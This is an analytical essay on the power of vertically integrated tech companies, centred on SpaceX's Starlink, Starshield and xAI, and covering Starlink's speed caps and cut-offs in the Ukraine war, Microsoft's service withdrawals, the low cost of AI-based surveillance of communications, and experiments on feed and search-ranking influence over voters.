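Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the Grok models. It took over the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now owns rockets, satellites, a social network and a family of AI models. This makes it the closest real match to the company in the argument, although much of what people say about it concerns things it has not built.

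| Business | Operating | Licensed or bought | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet by dish | About 11,000 satellites, serving over 160 countries | 15,000 second-generation satellites in total | Far higher capacity per satellite |
| Mobile phones | Basic service outside normal coverage, through partner carriers | 65 MHz of spectrum; 15,000 phone satellites | A ground 5G network in the US from 2027 |
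| AI | Grok, X and data centres on the ground | | |
| AI in orbit | None | Up to one million data-centre satellites | First launches as early as 2028 |

Starlink pays for much of SpaceX's other work. Connectivity brought in $11.4 billion of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, and TechCentral's *Starlink wants to be your next mobile operator* describes the business as funding Musk's spending on AI. A company that sold only AI would have to raise that money from investors or lenders.

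SpaceX bought the 65 MHz from the American company EchoStar for $19.6 billion. In October 2026 it agreed to buy more spectrum, at frequencies that pass through walls more easily. The reported price is $8 billion, according to InfoCom's *Η SpaceX συμφώνησε να αποκτήσει φάσμα για δορυφορικό και επίγειο δίκτυο κινητής* (2026), and the FCC still had to approve the sale. Mediasat's *SpaceX Plans Its Own Nationwide US 5G Network Built on Qualcomm Gear* (2026) says SpaceX was reportedly negotiating to lease about 80,000 towers.

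Even with these purchases, SpaceX would be a small mobile operator. David Barden, an analyst at New Street Research, told TechCentral that it made no sense to try to copy with 65 MHz of spectrum what established American carriers had built with a combined total of roughly 1,000 MHz. All three large carriers have refused to lease SpaceX capacity on their networks. Huston's *The economics of SpaceX* (APNIC, 2026) gives a speed of about 4 megabits per second for a phone using current Starlink designs, compared with 200 to 500 on a 5G network. SpaceX expects its next satellites to carry over 100 times as much data as the present ones, but users in the same area would have to share that capacity.

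Musk has suggested that Starlink might eventually carry more than 90% of internet traffic. TMF Associates, a satellite consultancy, calls this "total nonsense" because nearly all of the heaviest users have fibre. Huston's comparison supports this view, since fibre in cities is already moving towards several times Starlink's speed for about a quarter of the price.

Owning the network could still help SpaceX sell its other products. Huston thinks investors value Starlink as a "control point" that brings in customers, who then use X, Grok and a payment service. He expects this strategy to fail. Mobile carriers once hoped to run the apps on their customers' phones, but other companies built those apps instead. Apple and Google had more success by charging fees in their app stores, but regulators around the world have been forcing those fees down.

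Huston's conclusion about profit does not carry over to power. Mobile carriers never earned much from apps, but they could still disconnect subscribers. Likewise, SpaceX could fail to sell Grok to Starlink's customers and still be able to switch off their terminals.

### The licence for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to the FCC to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. SpaceX described the plan as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the full power of the Sun, as quoted in the FCC's public notice inviting comment on the application (FCC, 2026). The FCC approved most of the application on 25 November (order DA 26-1273). Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked it to refuse, partly because of the risk of collisions (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026).

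The order permits less than the headlines suggested. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the satellites are meant to communicate mainly by laser, and that the FCC approved specific radio frequencies for backup links and emergency control. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX must file another application before placing any of the satellites higher.

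SpaceX also has to meet deadlines, or the permission lapses. One satellite must be working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. SpaceX expects to start in 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. It would then need to add about 35 satellites a day until late 2035. The world launched just over 4,000 payloads in 2025, or about 11 a day, so this is roughly three times that rate. If SpaceX waited until the 2033 deadline, it would need to add about 137 a day for two years. Meeting the deadlines depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which flew its first operational mission to deploy satellites in 2026.

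Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* says that SpaceX's first design carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, about as much as one rack of AI servers draws on the ground. If SpaceX launched a million of these satellites, they would use 120 gigawatts, almost a quarter of average American electricity generation in 2025. They would not have to wait for grid connections. But nobody has shown that such satellites can shed their heat cheaply enough, or that launching computers costs less than connecting them to power on Earth.

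SpaceX's licence isn't exclusive. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied for its own orbital data centres. Google launched a test craft with four AI chips in October 2026, and China had launched one of its own a month earlier. But only SpaceX has permission on this scale. Brendan Carr, chairman of the regulator that granted it, presented the project as a matter of American leadership in AI. When Amazon questioned the plan in March, Carr suggested the company concentrate on launching its own satellites.

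### Google, Amazon and Meta

Google is strong in more layers than SpaceX. It owns some undersea cables outright and shares others, designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three largest cloud services and makes the Gemini models. It also makes Android, which runs on most of the world's smartphones, and the search engine most people use. It has no satellite internet network, and few armies depend on it for communications at the front. In most countries, cutting off Google's services would disrupt daily life far more than cutting off Starlink.

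Amazon has the largest cloud business, its own AI chips and a satellite network that is years behind Starlink. In April 2026 it announced that it would buy Globalstar, whose satellites provide emergency messaging on iPhones. The purchase will give Amazon a phone service sooner than it could have built one. Its weak point is that it depends on other companies for launches, including Blue Origin, which Bezos owns separately, and its rival SpaceX.

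Meta's strength is in applications. More than three billion people use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp every day, and the company also part-owns cables and develops AI models. But most of these people use its apps on phones running Apple's or Google's software, so Meta is exposed to those companies' decisions despite its billions of users. When Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users in 2021, Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

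### Large shares and weak positions

These combinations are less powerful than they look, because a company can own a layer without being good at it. Google promoted its social network, Google+, across its other products for years, then closed it to the public in 2019 because too few people used it. SpaceX has the world's dominant satellite network, yet Grok received only about 3% of chatbot visits in January 2026, according to Similarweb.

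A large market share also doesn't translate directly into power over a state. Starlink still has no licence to sell subscriptions in South Africa, where the law requires historically disadvantaged groups to own 30% of a licensed operator. SpaceX says it can't meet this condition and has never applied. In December 2025 the communications minister instructed the regulator to accept investment programmes instead, which would have suited SpaceX, but the regulator closed that route in May 2026.

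Integration can even give a state more leverage over a company. In 2024, when X would not comply with court orders in Brazil, the Supreme Court froze Starlink's bank accounts there to cover X's fines. The two were then separate companies with the same controlling shareholder. Now that SpaceX owns both, a government in dispute with X has a clearer reason to target Starlink.

Market shares can also make a company look less powerful than it is. Starlink's ten million subscribers are less than 1% of the world's fixed broadband connections and would add about half a point to that market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But those subscribers include Ukrainian army units that have no comparable way to communicate at the front. An army in the middle of a battle has to use the terminals it already has and can't wait for Amazon's satellites, as a government choosing an internet supplier for its schools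 could.

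## Cutting off or limiting a service that a state depends on

SpaceX can hurt an army that depends on Starlink by changing a setting so that the service still works for a field hospital but fails for a drone flying overhead.

### How an operator limits service

A Starlink terminal identifies itself whenever it connects, and the network needs the terminal's location so that a satellite can aim a beam at it. A series of locations also gives the terminal's speed. SpaceX can make service conditional on a terminal's identity, location or speed.

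A provider can limit service by identity, using a list of approved terminals. Ukraine has had such a list since February 2026. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) explains that the Ukrainian government compiles the list and SpaceX blocks every terminal in the country that isn't on it. Civilians register at post offices and government service centres, and the army has a separate channel. The list depends on reliable registration, and a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals.

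A geofence stops service beyond a set boundary. Starlink, for example, does not work over Russia. Zelensky said his defence ministry had asked for American approval and over $1 billion in funding to use it there, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

Speed limits can single out many attack drones because these fly faster than any lorry, while a dish on a roof doesn't move. Under a rule SpaceX introduced in early 2026, a Starlink terminal in Ukraine reboots if it goes faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The reboot cuts the pilot's link to the drone in mid-flight.

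Providers of software and cloud services can suspend a customer's account. The customer keeps its own computers but loses access to the email, files and programs on the provider's servers.

An operator can also keep the service running and charge more for it. During the war with Iran in 2026, SpaceX told the Pentagon that some users paying about $5,000 per terminal for Starlink should have been buying Starshield, its military service, at five times the price. The dispute appears in a Reuters explainer, *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*

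### What a threat is worth

The harm a state faces from a cut-off is roughly its loss per month multiplied by its substitution time in months:

harm = monthly loss × substitution time

If a country would lose $2 billion a month without a service and would need 18 months to replace it, the harm is $36 billion. If the country prepares in advance and cuts the replacement time to nine months, the harm falls to $18 billion, so the company's leverage also halves. The formula assumes that the loss stays constant until the replacement is ready. If the country instead restores the service gradually, so that the loss falls steadily to zero over the 18 months, the total is also $18 billion.

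Whether the state gives in depends on what the company wants and how likely the company is to act. If the concession would cost $10 billion and a cut-off would cause $36 billion in harm, giving in is cheaper once the state puts the chance of a cut-off above about 28%. With the shorter substitution time, that threshold rises to 56%.

A company's threat is credible only if carrying it out would leave the company better off than backing down. The company would lose the country's payments and might face lawsuits, retaliation and the loss of other customers who no longer trust it. Backing down would avoid these losses, but the company would give up the concession and make its next threat harder to believe. If the company earns $50 million a month from the country, losing that income for 18 months would cost it $900 million. If other customers worth $5 billion also left, the total cost would be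 $5.9 billion.

A quarrel in 2025 shows how mutual dependence can restrain both sides. President Trump threatened to end government support for Musk's companies, and Musk said SpaceX would withdraw its Dragon spacecraft, the only American vehicle certified to carry people to the International Space Station. Musk dropped the threat the same day. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them, according to Lidovky.cz's *Trumpova vláda se chtěla zbavit smluv s Muskem. Zjistila, že ho potřebuje* (2025), which retells a Wall Street Journal story. The government had few other suppliers, but it was also one of SpaceX's largest customers.

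The formula works less well in war, because losses don't build up evenly. An army that loses its communications for one night may permanently lose a position, even if service returns in the morning.

### Ukraine, 2022 to 2025

SpaceX's first Starlink terminals arrived in Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that the country had about 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025, and that only half had come through official channels. Ukrainian units use them to share intelligence, watch live video from drones and direct artillery.

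In 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet off occupied Crimea with explosive-laden sea drones that relied on Starlink. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson originally wrote that Musk told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the coast during the attack. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea, according to Snopes (2023). The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, issued a slightly different correction. According to the Daily Wire, the Post wrote that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began.

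In both versions, Musk refused the request. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). He also argued that American sanctions on Russia barred SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without government permission, and said he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to switch it on. Snopes asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions applied but received no reply before publication. If they did apply, Musk was partly following US law.

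Another episode from 2022 is closer to a real shutdown. Three people told Reuters that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. According to Brovko's summary of the story, *Reuters: Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*, engineers disabled at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops. Ukraine still retook Beryslav that November.

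In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was limiting how Starlink could be used to control drones. Ukraine's military drones later came to rely on Starshield, which SpaceX sells under government contracts, mainly to the Pentagon. Starshield has stronger encryption and its own terminals, but its communications service still runs on Starlink's satellites.

Early in 2025, American negotiators allegedly threatened to restrict Ukraine's access to Starlink unless it signed a deal on critical minerals. *Всемогущий Starlink* (2026), Focus.ua's version of a Foreign Policy article, reports that Musk denied any such link. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement that April, but it also needed American weapons and intelligence, so nobody can tell how much the alleged threat contributed.

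### February 2026: Russia loses access

Russian troops also used Starlink, with terminals bought through third countries and registered to front men. By late 2025 they were attaching them to attack drones, which struck targets up to 250 km behind the front. On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly using Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that the 90 km/h rule was in force by 31 January and that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the list of approved terminals on 2 February.

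Russian soldiers went back to radios and wired field telephones. American military intelligence and the US command in Europe judged that losing the terminals had "temporarily yet significantly" degraded Russian capabilities, according to *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a report to Congress by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometres between January and March, its first net gain since 2023.

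Starlink was probably not the only cause. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory* notes that the Russian authorities had also restricted Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units relied on, at about the same time. The Insider adds that Ukraine had moved large forces to the area. The early effects were also uncertain. The Insider gives estimates ranging from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres for the ground Ukraine retook in less than a week. It also reports that clashes fell from 338 on 1 February to no more than 200 a day over the next week, but 1 February was unusually violent, as the daily average for January and February was about 180.

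Even the full 400 square kilometres was only about a third of one percent of the territory Russia held. According to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, Russia kept its overall military advantage and began a new offensive at the end of March.

### October and November 2026: Ukraine's drones slow down

By the summer of 2026 Ukraine was using Starshield to steer strike drones on missions of 50 to 200 km against Russian supply lines, sometimes launching more than 50 in a day. Stefan Korshak, a defence correspondent at the Kyiv Post, cites Ukrainian sources who said these attacks had cut road deliveries of fuel by 60%. Ukraine also put Starshield on interceptor drones, which chase the jet-powered Shahed drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities.

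During the night of 13 to 14 October, Starshield terminals began without warning to lose their connection when moving faster than about 160 km/h (100 mph). The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry said connections were stable above 400 km/h (The Indian Express, 2026).

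The limit returned around 10 November. Two days later Zelensky said that it applied along the whole front and over occupied territory. By late November Ukrainian officials were reporting normal service over Ukrainian-controlled land, and military sources told the Kyiv Independent that the limit applied only over Russian-occupied land. Zelensky objected to where the speed limit applied as well as to the limit itself. Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia. The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* quotes him as arguing that extending restrictions to occupied land meant "partially recognizing" it as not Ukraine's.

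The military effects were immediate. Oko Gora, a Ukrainian group that monitors the war from public sources, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's daily average. Daily counts vary with factors such as the weather and commanders' decisions to ground drones, so 71% may overstate the lasting effect. Kuragina also cites a commander whose unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

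Later accounts differ on how bad the damage was. Korshak thought the October cap had in effect shut down the strike campaign. In November, a drone pilot described "a gradual loss of efficiency" to the Wall Street Journal, saying his unit needed more drones to hit each target (*How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, reprinted in Mint). Units that used terminals in fixed positions and pilots of short-range drones, which mostly use radio, hardly noticed the cap.

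The effect on air defence is harder to measure. Russia's jet-powered drones can exceed 400 km/h, so an interceptor limited to 160 km/h has little chance of catching one. The Ukrainian air force had put its interception rate at about 80% in early October. Zelensky said some drones had got through because of the limit, but nobody has published a comparable rate for the weeks it was in force.

### Who gave the order?

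The Americans who could have ordered the limit have all denied doing so. Most of the statements in the table come from TechRadar, the Reuters explainer and The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military*.

| Source of the account | What they said | What it would imply about company power |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, citing US officials and others | Musk personally ordered the October slowdown | The head of a company could weaken an army in wartime, even through a service sold under US government contracts |
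| Reuters, citing two US officials and a Western official | The October order came from inside the White House | The power belonged to SpaceX's home state, and the company carried out its decision |
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits on Starshield | SpaceX could not set Starshield's limits on its own |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio | The White House gave no order, and decisions about Starlink belong to Musk | The company decided, and the government left it to do so |
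| Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon issued no directive, and Ukraine needed to comply with the terms of service | The company's terms could constrain a state at war |
| SpaceX | It imposed no restrictions; it blamed a technical issue in its reply to Kyiv | Nobody used the power deliberately, but Ukraine depended on SpaceX for a repair |
| Zelensky | The limits were deliberate, and his team thought SpaceX had imposed them | The company had power of its own, or shared it with Washington |

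Some of these accounts are compatible, since the White House could have asked for a limit without a formal Pentagon directive, and Musk could then have instructed his engineers. Antena 3's *WSJ* reports that John Cornyn, a Republican senator, doubted that Musk would have acted without at least the White House's tacit agreement. Some American officials insisted that Musk had acted alone, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026). Another source said Musk had spoken to senior members of the administration, including Trump, beforehand.

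Rubio's position is especially unclear. He said publicly that decisions about Starlink were Musk's, but according to Zelensky, he had said privately that the US government had more control over Starshield than SpaceX did. Both statements could be true, because Starlink and Starshield have different contracts.

Trump phoned Musk on about 22 October and asked him to relax the limits, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold by Antena 3. Service improved soon afterwards. If Musk did impose the limits, the American president could reverse that decision within days, while Ukraine's president could only ask. But the November limits were still in force over occupied territory at the end of the month, either because Trump did not ask again or because his request failed.

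### Two cases involving Microsoft

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked the account. Many Europeans took this as proof that the US government could use an American company to cut off an international institution.

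Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court and had stayed in contact with it while "disconnecting" Khan's account, according to Techzine. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to a committee of the UK Parliament for an inaccuracy in its evidence about these contacts and asked for a correction, but maintained that the court itself made decisions about its users' access. These statements are consistent with Khan losing his account because of the sanctions, but they contradict the claim that Microsoft cut off the whole court.

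The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German alternative, because it feared American reprisals. The German newspaper Handelsblatt first reported the decision, and Disroot's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* repeats the report. Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by promising to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, according to Fortune. The promise doesn't cover what Microsoft would do if it lost.

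In the other case, Microsoft withdrew a service on its own initiative. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. After a review, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including cloud storage and AI services, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The announcement covered only some services to one unit, not the Israeli military as a whole.

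By then the unit had apparently moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it did so within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft stopped its services from supporting the surveillance, but there is no sign that this ended the surveillance. In the formula, even a large monthly loss does little harm if the substitution time is a few days.

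### Can Ukraine switch?

Unit 8200's quick move supports the main objection to this route to power, that users will find another supplier. Switching is much slower for Ukraine's army. Its drone pilots already use mobile networks and chains of relay drones where they can. Mobile networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam, while relays need expensive equipment and often delay the video.

Ukraine also has HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that works inside Russia. According to Mint, Ukraine used it for some of the munitions in a November attack on the bridge between Crimea and Russia. Delo.ua's *Выйти из орбиты Маска* is more cautious, because the Ukrainian officer who described the operation said drones had relayed the video but did not name the communications system. HiSKY needs specialists on hand during each mission, so Ukraine will probably save it for the most valuable targets.

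Fire Point, a Ukrainian drone maker, found another way around the cap, but its director estimated that the workaround provided only 15 to 20% of Starshield's capability. Many Ukrainian drones also have SpaceX equipment built in, and changing it often requires returning the drone to the factory.

The larger alternatives are mostly unfinished. The table compares them with Starlink, which has about 11,000 satellites. The figures for the European and Canadian networks come from Irtafax's *Союзники США шукають альтернативи Starlink після обмежень для України*.

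| Network | Satellites | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| OneWeb (Eutelsat, France and Britain) | About 650 in orbit | Already in Ukraine, with little spare capacity; target of over 1,300 satellites by 2030 |
| Lightspeed (Telesat, Canada) | 225 planned | Full commercial service around March 2028 |
| IRIS² (European Union) | 348 planned | First launches in 2029 |
| Amazon Leo (United States) | 212 launched by the end of February 2026; 3,232 planned | No date for military service in Ukraine |
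| Guowang (China) | 216 launched by about July 2026; about 13,000 planned | No announced service for Ukraine |

OneWeb is the only network in the table that Ukraine already uses at any scale. Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink* reports that Eutelsat has sold all its available capacity there. OneWeb's terminals cost about 45 times as much as Starlink's and are so much bigger that they are hard to fit on drones, according to El Badil's *مخاوف أوروبية من الاعتماد على Starlink تدفع إلى بدائل بطيئة في البناء*, which retells a report in The Economist. IRIS² launches only begin in 2029, so the network will not be ready that year. Ukrainian officials hope for progress on a European alternative within five years.

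Amazon and China could build larger networks, but relying on either would make Ukraine dependent in a different way. Amazon is American, so switching to its network would protect Ukraine from Musk's decisions but not from the White House's. China is a close partner of Russia. In March 2025, The Kyiv Independent's *China is more likely than the EU to replace Starlink* argued that Russia would probably get a Chinese substitute before Ukraine got one from its allies.

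How long Ukraine would need to replace the service therefore depends on what it uses the service for. Fixed headquarters can switch to OneWeb or fibre now, if someone pays for the equipment. HiSKY can support occasional attacks on valuable targets. Operating thousands of fast drones a month requires a network that probably won't exist before the end of the decade. Ukraine's Starshield contract expires in mid-2027, years before IRIS² could replace it.

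Ukraine can also reduce its monthly loss while it waits by using drones that fly below SpaceX's speed cap. On 1 December the Ukrainian company Ptashka presented a strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just below the cap. The drone would still fail if SpaceX lowered the cap to 130 km/h.

A cut-off would directly cost SpaceX little. At the business tariff of about 2,500 hryvnias a month quoted by Delo.ua, 200,000 terminals would bring in very roughly $140 million a year, or little more than 1% of Starlink's 2025 revenue. This excludes Starshield, whose contracts Washington holds. The loss of trust elsewhere could cost much more. After the October limits, European governments and Canada stepped up work on networks under their own control, and Poland's foreign minister, whose government helps pay for Ukraine's Starlink service, warned Musk that he was damaging his brand. But European governments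 can't leave Starlink quickly either, so SpaceX won't bear most of that cost for several years.

### Why blocking is easier than directing

SpaceX can stop a drone from reaching its target by breaking the link, without the pilot's cooperation. Making Ukraine accept a peace deal would be much harder, because Ukraine's government would have to decide that the deal was better than its other options. Without fast drones, it could still fly slow ones, buy HiSKY terminals, appeal to Congress or bear the losses.

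The 2026 limits are a partial test of this. Trump's administration wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times they believed the November limits were a way to pressure Kyiv during peace talks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). The drones that hit refineries did not use Starshield, so a speed limit could not stop them and could only hurt Ukraine elsewhere for continuing the attacks. The Straits Times' *Zelensky says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine’s defences* reports that Ukraine was still attacking refineries in the weeks before 12 November.

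This test is weak because nobody admitted to setting the limits or publicly said what would end them. The limits may have had a purpose other than directing Ukraine, and Kyiv may have made concessions in private. But the secrecy would have made the limits less useful for directing Ukraine, because a government can't trade a concession for restored service unless it knows who controls the service and what they want.

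SpaceX came closer to steering the war, because changes to its service settings hurt Russia in February and Ukraine in October. Such changes might decide the winner of a very even war, but in this one Ukraine regained a small area after the February change, and its soldiers had to fight for it.

In peacetime, a state that lowered a tax only because it had no other supplier could raise it again once it had one.

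## Watching and shaping what people read, say and are told

If a company persuaded voters that a tax was a bad idea, the government might keep the tax low for years, even after finding another supplier. Persuading voters is easier for a company that knows what they are already saying to one another.

### What each operator can see

An official drafting a tax on digital services might read the news online, save her draft in cloud storage, message a colleague and ask a chatbot to check her wording.

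A reader's internet carrier knows who she is, roughly where she is, when she is online and how much data she sends. Most websites encrypt their pages, so the carrier can't read the article she is reading. It can usually see which site she is visiting, because her computer looks up the site's address and names the site when it opens the connection. Newer protocols encrypt these steps too. A virtual private network (VPN) also hides them from the carrier, but the VPN company can then see them.

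The cloud host encrypts her stored draft but normally holds the keys, so the encryption protects her from thieves more than from the host. Contracts, internal controls and the law limit what the host's staff may open. Her ministry could keep the keys itself, but the host's software could then do much less with the files.

A social media company sees what a user posts, what she searches for and how long she pauses on each video. If she messages a colleague on WhatsApp or Signal, only their devices can decrypt the message, but WhatsApp still sees whom she messages and when.

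The chatbot provider usually sees the most revealing material. Encryption protects a user's text on its way to the provider but not from the provider, because the model must process readable text to answer. People also tell chatbots about unfinished plans and private worries that they would never post. If a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no outside company receives the text.

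In mid-January 2026 SpaceX changed Starlink's privacy policy so that it could use personal information "to train our machine learning or artificial intelligence models". The data that Jeans and Roulette (2026) list in *Musk's Starlink updates privacy policy to allow consumer data to train AI* are mostly what Starlink holds as a carrier: location, contact and credit card details, and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Duong (2026), in *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally*, notes that SpaceX also removed a statement that it was not knowingly selling user information. Customers have to opt out if they don't want "third-party collaborators", which the policy doesn't define, to train AI on their data. According to Jud (2026), in *Starlink's now using customer data for AI training*, these outside companies may in limited cases use the data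 for "their own independent purposes".

SpaceX took over xAI within weeks, so the carrier and the AI developer now belong to one company. The new terms cover only what SpaceX may do with the data, so they aren't evidence of what it has done. Location is probably the most sensitive item on the list for an army, but SpaceX needed it anyway to run the service.

Companies have used such data against people who were investigating them. Uber used information from its app and other sources to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally, and showed them a fake version of the app with cars that did not exist. The New York Times exposed the programme, called Greyball, in 2017. Greyball helped Uber block enforcement in cities such as Portland, Oregon, but gave it no control over what the cities did once they found out. In 2022 ByteDance, which owned TikTok, admitted that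 employees had used journalists' IP addresses to check whether the journalists had been near staff suspected of leaking, but the employees did not find the leakers.

### Reading everything

Until recently, an operator could collect far more text than its staff could read. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees to watch a population of 16 million, and still relied on a large network of informers.

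AI removes most of this labour. If 50 million adults in a country each write or say 5,000 words a day that a company's systems can access, they produce 250 billion words a day. A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 115,000, so the company would need more than two million people to read everything. Language models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. At ten cents per million tokens, a typical price for a small model in 2025, a model could read it all for about $33,000 a day. Transcribing speech and writing reports would cost extra, but the total would still be small for a large company.

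AI can read people's communications cheaply, but it still makes mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand as a threat to the company, it would raise 50,000 false alarms a day. Better models could check those alarms, and the company could also watch fewer people. Watching a few hundred regulators, judges and journalists would be enough for many purposes, if they used the company's services and did not encrypt their important communications.

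### Ranking feeds and search results

A platform can also influence people by choosing what they see first. Facebook ran the largest experiment of this kind on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already pressed an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

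The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message, while the message without faces had no measurable effect. They estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, of which 280,000 came from close friends of the people who saw it. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that a repeat during the 2012 presidential election again raised turnout.

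Facebook chose the recipients at random, but a company could send such a message only to one side's supporters. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If the message raised turnout by the measured 0.39 percentage points, it would have had to reach about 138,000 people who preferred Al Gore to bring out 537 more votes for him. The margin of error runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, so the number of people needed could be under 80,000 or close to a million.

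Search rankings can affect opinions as well as turnout. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about candidates through a mock search engine that placed pages favouring one candidate at the top. The paper reports shifts of 20% or more towards the favoured candidate. The percentage is relative to the candidate's initial support, so a rise from 50 to 60 supporters per hundred participants counts as 20%.

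Most of the American participants were choosing between Australian politicians they knew little about, which made them easy to influence. The Indian experiment is a better test because its 2,150 participants were voters in India's 2014 election, which was then under way. Communications of the ACM reports that Indians who knew little about the candidates were again easier to influence. Depending on the experiment, between none and a quarter of participants noticed the bias. Noticing it did not reliably protect them. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, reports that the 8.6% who noticed it in one large earlier American experiment shifted further than the rest. The experiments show that a search company could sway undecided people, but not that any has done so.

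Experiments on real social media feeds at first found nothing comparable. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm-ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the change altered what people saw and cut the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut by about a third the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources, and none of the eight attitudes they measured changed.

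*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 points more likely to hold Republican priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on people who were already using it. This may be because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

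If a feed's influence persists after its algorithm is turned off, turning it off is a poor way to measure that influence, and the Meta results are weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. But the X algorithm changed opinions about current issues without measurably changing which party people supported. The experiment shows that a feed can influence opinions but provides little evidence of what its owner intended, because it took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company.

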